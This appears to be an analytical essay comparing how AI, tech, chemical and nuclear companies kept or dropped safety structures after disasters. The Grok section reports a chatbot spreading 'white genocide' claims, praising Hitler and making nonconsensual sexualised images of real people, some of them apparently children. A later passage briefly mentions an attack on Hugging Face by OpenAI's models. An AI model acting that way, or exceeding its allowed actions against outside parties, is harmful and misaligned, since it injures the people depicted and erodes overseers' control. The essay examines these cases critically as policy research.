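A regulator's rule doesn't end when a company does. In April 2026 the California DMV announced rules for every autonomous vehicle manufacturer in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now submit a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. Before applying to run a commercial service with ordinary cars, it must also test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The rules expand collision reporting and let the department limit a fleet's size, speed or location instead of suspending the permit.

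The announcement doesn't mention Cruise, and the rules also opened California to driverless trucks, which the industry wanted, so Cruise is only a plausible influence on them. But any company that wants a permit in California now has to write a safety case, something Aurora had been using voluntarily since at least 2021.

### Meta's privacy review

Meta is a cleaner comparison because its business did not close. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused the company, then called Facebook, of violating a 2012 privacy order. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a new order lasting 20 years. A court approved the settlement in April 2020.

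The order requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document the result. An independent committee of directors oversees the programme, and an outside assessor examines it every two years. Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify each quarter that the company complies, and could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. As written, this oversight is stronger than any responsible-AI office described so far, but it doesn't cover most harms other than those to privacy.

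By the end of 2023, Meta had disbanded its Responsible AI team, which no regulator required. The company's privacy review, which was compulsory, went through the same layoffs and chatbot race, and Meta still had to do it afterwards. The compulsory structure lasted longer than the voluntary one, and this is about as close as the record comes to a fair test of the two.

The review itself has changed, however. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. According to the documents, Meta was considering automation even for sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people.

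Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex problems. That could be an improvement if it gives reviewers more time for hard cases. Zvika Krieger, who led Meta's responsible innovation work until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in the organisation that carried out the reviews. Michel Protti, who runs privacy compliance for Meta's products, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable.

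As of 2026, the order has about 14 years left. It requires reviews but leaves Meta much freedom over how much human attention each one gets. The assessor and the FTC must judge whether the automated version satisfies the order. In 2023, when people still did the reviews, the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied, citing gaps that the assessor had found. It proposed to bar Meta from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme met the order's requirements, which would have let an outsider block releases. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and challenged it in court.

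### Chatbots and young users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. On the day the case became public, Character.AI announced new protections for minors and a pop-up that would direct users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line.

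Character.AI took more steps as the legal pressure grew. In December 2024, after two families in Texas sued, the company described a separate model for teenagers. In March 2025 it introduced a weekly summary for parents of their children's activity. That May a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In October 2025, the day after two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November.

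These measures were voluntary in that no court had ordered them. But the company gave up a whole group of its users, a much larger sacrifice than removing a label from a photo app. Embarrassment alone might have led it to add the pop-up, but it seems unlikely that it would have imposed the ban without the lawsuits and the threat of legislation.

OpenAI responded similarly after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself in April 2025, sued it that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. The company acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In late September it introduced parental controls that let parents set quiet hours and receive a warning if their child seemed to be in acute distress. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages and apply stricter settings to those who seemed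 to be under 18. In court it denied responsibility for Raine's death.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also written to OpenAI in early September about deaths linked to chatbots. They were then deciding whether to oppose its restructuring, so the company had an unusually strong reason to satisfy them quickly.

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, announced in October 2025, is the weakest of the company's responses. Its eight members study subjects such as psychology, psychiatry and how people use technology. Ars Technica pointed out that none specialized in suicide prevention, although the lawsuits were about suicide. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the day it introduced the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The council may give good advice, but its design gives it no power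 to delay such a feature.

California turned some of these protections into law. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots there have had to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law requires less than Character.AI had already promised, since it lets minors keep chatting. But it also applies to competitors that made no such promise, and companies can't revoke it if their growth slows.

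In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the settlements required any safety measures or only money.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported, less than 11 months after the ban took effect. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the service will keep running and user data will go to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

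That exception protects information the company already has. The ban on open-ended chats is separate. Character.AI adopted it as a policy, so a new owner could reverse it unless the terms of sale or a settlement forbid that. A new owner would have to follow California's law either way, so although the law is a weaker protection than the ban, it may prove more dependable for a teenager who signs up next year.

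### Grok's repeated failures

xAI has made promises after several incidents with its chatbot, Grok. In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the chatbot receives before each conversation. It promised to publish those instructions, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up round-the-clock monitoring.

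Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had made the chatbot imitate users' extremist posts. xAI had kept its promise from May to publish the system prompt, which helped outsiders see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims and then deleted the line. But the review and monitoring it had also promised had either missed the problem or approved the change.

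In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to edit photographs of people to remove their clothes, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On 9 January 2026 X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which critics said turned the abuse into a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January X said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day and soon ordered xAI to stop producing such images. The European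 Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

The blocks seem to have achieved more in a week than the earlier outcries had in months, though advertisers, politicians and users were also complaining, so the regulators can't take all the credit. But when Reuters reporters tested Grok after the new limits, using photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for most of their first set of requests, even after they warned it that the subjects had not consented. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days and Indonesia after about three weeks, once X had promised or introduced safeguards.

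Regulators had a stronger basis for acting in January than in the previous May and July, because many countries prohibit sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented, and the people pictured could complain or sue. A false claim about South Africa may mislead millions of people without giving any of them grounds to sue. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that public authorities could close this gap by holding companies accountable for harms to society at large, which would make those harms expensive enough for investors to notice.

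### Duties met on paper

| Measure | Who required it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety department | Nobody | About two years, until the sale; part of its work continued at Aurora |
| Cruise's chief safety officer | Nobody | One year, until the robotaxi business closed |
| Cruise's compliance programme | Federal prosecutors | Three years on paper; GM ended the robotaxi business within a month |
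| Meta's privacy review | The FTC and a court | In force since 2020 and due to last until 2040, but much more automated |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors | Nobody | The company went bankrupt within 11 months; a new owner may keep it |
| xAI's promised review of changes to Grok's instructions | Nobody | It failed to prevent another scandal within eight weeks |

Legal obligations helped most at Meta, where the business continued and they ran for a long time. They could not preserve a safety structure at Cruise once the owner had decided to leave the market. Half a dozen cases are too few to give a reliable average, and regulators tend to step in after the worst incidents, when a company might have made larger changes anyway.

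A serious objection to counting years is that a company can meet a legal duty with symbolic structures like those Edelman found among American employers. In 2020 the legal scholar Ari Waldman argued that companies treat privacy law similarly, producing assessments and audit trails that substitute for actual protection. Rohit Chopra, one of two FTC commissioners who voted against Facebook's order, said it did little to change the business model that had led to the violations. If Meta now approves most of its launches by questionnaire, the review could last until 2040 while protecting fewer people every year.

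But when the law requires a report, someone outside the company has a reason to read it and the power to act if it is false. Cruise had to send NHTSA a written account of the crash within a day, and it did so on time but left out the dragging. That omission was a crime because federal rules required the report, whereas in a voluntary statement to the press it would have been a public-relations problem.

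## What drug, chemical and nuclear companies did after disasters

Most AI companies' safety structures are less than ten years old, and hardly anybody has measured whether they reduce harm. Drug, chemical and nuclear companies have had decades to respond to their disasters. American chemical plants have had to report their toxic emissions since 1987, and nuclear operators count every automatic shutdown, so in these industries we can ask both whether a safety structure lasted and whether it worked.

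### Learning and forgetting at drug companies

After NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, it hired more safety staff, gave them higher status and tightened its procedures. Over the years, NASA again gave more weight to avoiding launch delays, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler used the two accidents to develop a theory of how organisations learn and then forget. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), they tested it on companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

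A company had a "serious error" if it withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve its new drug, or one of its drug labels gained a boxed warning. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*, 48 of the 146 companies had such an error in those years.

The researchers couldn't observe what managers were paying attention to, so they inferred it from what the companies did. They treated clinical trials and scientific articles about those trials as signs of attention to safety, and new patent applications as a sign of attention to innovation. After a serious error, companies ran more and larger trials, published more about them and applied for fewer patents. These changes then faded.

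These changes could have other causes. A company that has just lost a drug may have less money for inventing new ones, and the FDA may want more trials before it reconsiders a drug it has rejected. But these causes less easily explain why the company also did extra safety work on its other products. A more serious limitation is that trials and articles measure effort, not whether patients came to less harm.

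Polidoro explained the cycle for managers in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016), an article that the businessman Fernando Fischmann reposted:

1. A serious error brings pressure from the public, customers and regulators, and the company needs to find out what went wrong.
2. Safety gets more money and more of managers' time, at the expense of other goals. The company holds a product back until somebody shows that it is safe.
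3. Some time passes without another serious error. The public loses interest, and the company starts to treat its good record as proof that the danger has gone.
4. People who remember the error leave, and new executives arrive with other priorities. Small anomalies begin to look normal.
5. The company now launches a product unless somebody shows that it is unsafe, which makes the next serious error more likely.

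An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and federal investigators then pressed the company to focus on safety. BP had a second disaster in 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11. Courts later found that BP had kept cutting costs despite the risks.

The third step is the hardest to prevent, because it follows from success. Liu and Triantis simulated the cycle in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*. In their model, the companies most focused on safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. The simulation contains no new data, but it illustrates why a careful company might become careless without anyone intending it.

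Ethics staff at technology companies described a similar cycle to Ahlawat and colleagues, in which the staff's influence grew during a crisis and shrank afterwards. The cycle also suggests that a lasting reform would need to protect the burden of proof. OpenAI's new rule for pausing training after an alarm does this, but nobody knows yet whether the rule will last through a few years without a crisis.

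Polidoro told the university that no company in the sample had managed to focus strongly on both safety and its other goals at once. If AI companies are similar, merging safety teams with research teams, as OpenAI did in July 2026, won't stop safety and other goals from competing for attention, but it may make that competition harder for outsiders to see.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. In the United States, the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a code called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

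The code contained ten principles and more than 100 management practices. It specified which programmes and specialists companies should have, but each company set its own targets. For example, the code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but ten years later it had not expelled anyone.

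Those details come from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), in which King and Lenox also tested whether the code reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility with others of its size and type.

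Members were larger, better known and more polluting for their sector than non-members, and they reduced their pollution more slowly. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. But that test had little data, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that membership showed no sign of helping.

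The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those ten years. A member could have truthfully reported large reductions and wrongly credited the code for them, and only the comparison with non-members reveals the error. AI companies' progress reports rarely allow such a comparison.

These results could be misleading if companies with the worst problems joined to get help, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If officials in New Jersey make Dow Chemical clean up a plant there, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has to do some of the work anyway. But Dow has no new local reason to cut pollution at its Louisiana plant. The researchers compared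 many plants in that position to estimate the effect of membership itself.

Their early draft found no reduction in pollution, and in some tests a rise. In the 2013 published version, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they concluded that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of cuts.

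### Fewer accidents, more pollution

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, also studied accidents, which the code seems to have reduced. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents* counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members had 1.59 accidents a year per 100 plants, against 1.12 for non-members, but members' plants may have been more dangerous to begin with. After adjusting for this and for companies' reasons for joining, the paper estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

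I trust the direction of this result more than its size. It implies that without the code, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the non-members' rate. The researchers also estimated that membership prevented 5.75 accidents per 100 plants of the kinds most closely related to the code. Those accidents are a subset of all accidents, so the two estimates can't both be right. Both were statistically significant only at the 10% level, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. A simpler method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

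If the code did prevent accidents while pollution got worse, it probably worked better on accidents because companies already had a financial reason to prevent them. An accident exposes a company to lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers also want a safer plant. Preventing accidents often takes closer attention from managers, which the code encouraged through self-audits, the chief executive's signature and regular meetings where executives pressed one another to comply. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and because the law did not restrict some of the chemicals, a company might gain nothing by releasing less of them.

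The Responsible Care code did protect the chemical industry's share prices. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how an accident at one company affected the shares of others in the same business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost the others about 0.3% of their value. After Bhopal the loss rose to about 1.1%, and once the code existed it was negligible. Barnett and King think that members' openness and better emergency response reassured people. They may be right, but the smaller losses also gave companies less reason to make a careless competitor improve.

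From 2005 the association required outside certification, as critics had wanted. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 facilities inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions either. Perhaps the required programmes achieved little even when certifiers could confirm that a plant had them.

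Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones.

Responsible Care grew out of a disaster and has lasted more than 35 years. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), published by the association now called the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. But for most of that time there is little evidence that the program made plants cleaner, so survival alone is a poor test of AI companies' frameworks and offices.

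### Nuclear inspectors after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and drained the reactor's coolant. Because of a faulty indicator light, the operators thought the valve was closed, and part of the core melted. By the end of that year, industry leaders had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects plants and trains their staff. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it.

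*Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011) and *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) describe how the institute works. Mike Wallace was a senior executive at a nuclear utility and James Ellis used to run the institute, so both had reason to think well of it.

A team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities visits a plant and examines how it operates. The utilities help write the standards, but INPO makes the final decision. Ellis compares the inspection to an open-book quiz, since plants know the criteria in advance. The team gives the plant a numerical grade and briefs the utility's chief executive, who might never have read a technical report, on the plant's failings in front of the managers who have to fix them.

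The reports are confidential, but a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance premium or reduce its cover. If the plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the utility's board, and INPO's pressure can get executives replaced or the plant shut down. INPO also has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to close. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

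INPO's influence grew over time. Some members challenged it in its first five years, but after a review by senior executives it had more authority than before. At AI companies, by contrast, review bodies have often been strongest in the months after a scandal.

According to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, competing utilities accepted such intrusive inspections because they realised after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. INPO's founding chairman told Rees that each licence holder was a hostage of every other. A well-run utility therefore had a selfish reason to want a badly run one inspected, and to lend some of its best engineers for the job.

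In the 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2011 it produced 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO wasn't the only cause of these improvements, because the NRC also became stricter and utilities earn more when their plants run without interruption. A record of smooth running is also weak evidence about the risk of a very rare disaster.

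Critics say nuclear oversight later weakened. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission hired 146 inspectors after the accident, and that the stricter rules made nuclear plants much less profitable. In the 1990s a Republican Congress threatened the commission's budget, and by the end of the decade the fines the commission issued had dropped markedly. The article also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists report on 14 near-misses at American plants in 2010, which found that the commission audited only about 5% of plants' activities each year.

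This is mostly a criticism of the regulator, but it matters for INPO too, because utilities had organised themselves partly to avoid harsher rules, and a weaker regulator gives them less reason to do so. INPO's figures stayed good after the fines fell, which suggests that inspection and insurance kept working for some time with less pressure from fines. But the commission kept its power to close a plant, so the industry has not shown that it could manage without a regulator.

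### Conditions for lasting self-regulation

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to punish it. Later studies of certification support the need for sanctions, since outside auditors alone made no measurable difference. The nuclear industry also had shared liability, meaning that one company's failure hurt its competitors, and a regulator that could step in if self-regulation failed.

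| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Worse insurance terms, and pressure that can lead to a shutdown | In California, a fine of up to $1 million for breaking a published framework |
| Shared liability | Strong after Bhopal, then much weaker | Strong, because one accident could threaten every plant | Weak, because competitors can gain when one company stops |
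| Informed inspectors | Outside certifiers from 2005 | Experienced staff, and engineers from other plants | Embedded assessors, at the companies' invitation |
| Regulator in reserve | Yes, but with no limits on some of the pollutants | The NRC, which can close a plant | The European Commission, which can fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model; no similar federal power in the United States |

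Shared liability is the least reliable of these conditions. It gives companies a reason to organise, but they can protect their shared reputation by improving either safety or publicity. Chemical companies seem to have done some of each. Nuclear utilities were less able to rely on publicity because INPO's grades affected their insurance regardless of public opinion.

INPO is also the only clear success here, and it had all four conditions at once, so we can't tell which were necessary. After Deepwater Horizon, a national commission recommended that oil and gas companies set up a similar body. Ellis nonetheless doubts that other industries can reproduce INPO, and his reasons apply strongly to AI.

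### Where the comparison with AI is weak

American utilities mostly served separate regions, so they competed less than AI companies do. They also used much the same technology and had few secrets to protect, which made it easy to let another utility's engineers inspect their plants. Anthropic would be unlikely to let OpenAI's researchers inspect its training runs. Even METR, which isn't a competitor, had to leave most of its best evidence out of its report on Anthropic. But AI is more like nuclear power than chemicals in that a handful of companies build the leading models. King and Lenox count INPO's small membership among the reasons it succeeded.

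AI products also change much faster. A reactor runs for decades, so an inspector can apply what she learned at one plant to another years later. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for in the old one. Standards for AI would need constant revision, and each revision would give companies a chance to loosen them.

The harm also differs. Bhopal killed thousands of people, whereas many of the AI incidents that led to new structures involved insults, mislabelled photographs or an unpopular contract. It would be unfair to expect a rude chatbot to lead to an institution like INPO. But Three Mile Island killed nobody outright, and the nuclear industry still acted because it could see how much worse the accident might have been. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models had some of the same effect in 2026, contributing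 to a pause in training and closer outside scrutiny.

Finally, failure is much harder to measure in AI. King and Lenox could compare companies because the law required every large plant to report its emissions in pounds, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no such register, and its incident databases depend on what journalists notice. A person who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never find out that it was bad. Even with excellent records, researchers found that Responsible Care looked harmful when they measured pollution and useful when they measured accidents. To find out whether an AI company's review office works, researchers would first have to decide which harms it was supposed to prevent, then find a way to count them, including at companies without such an office.
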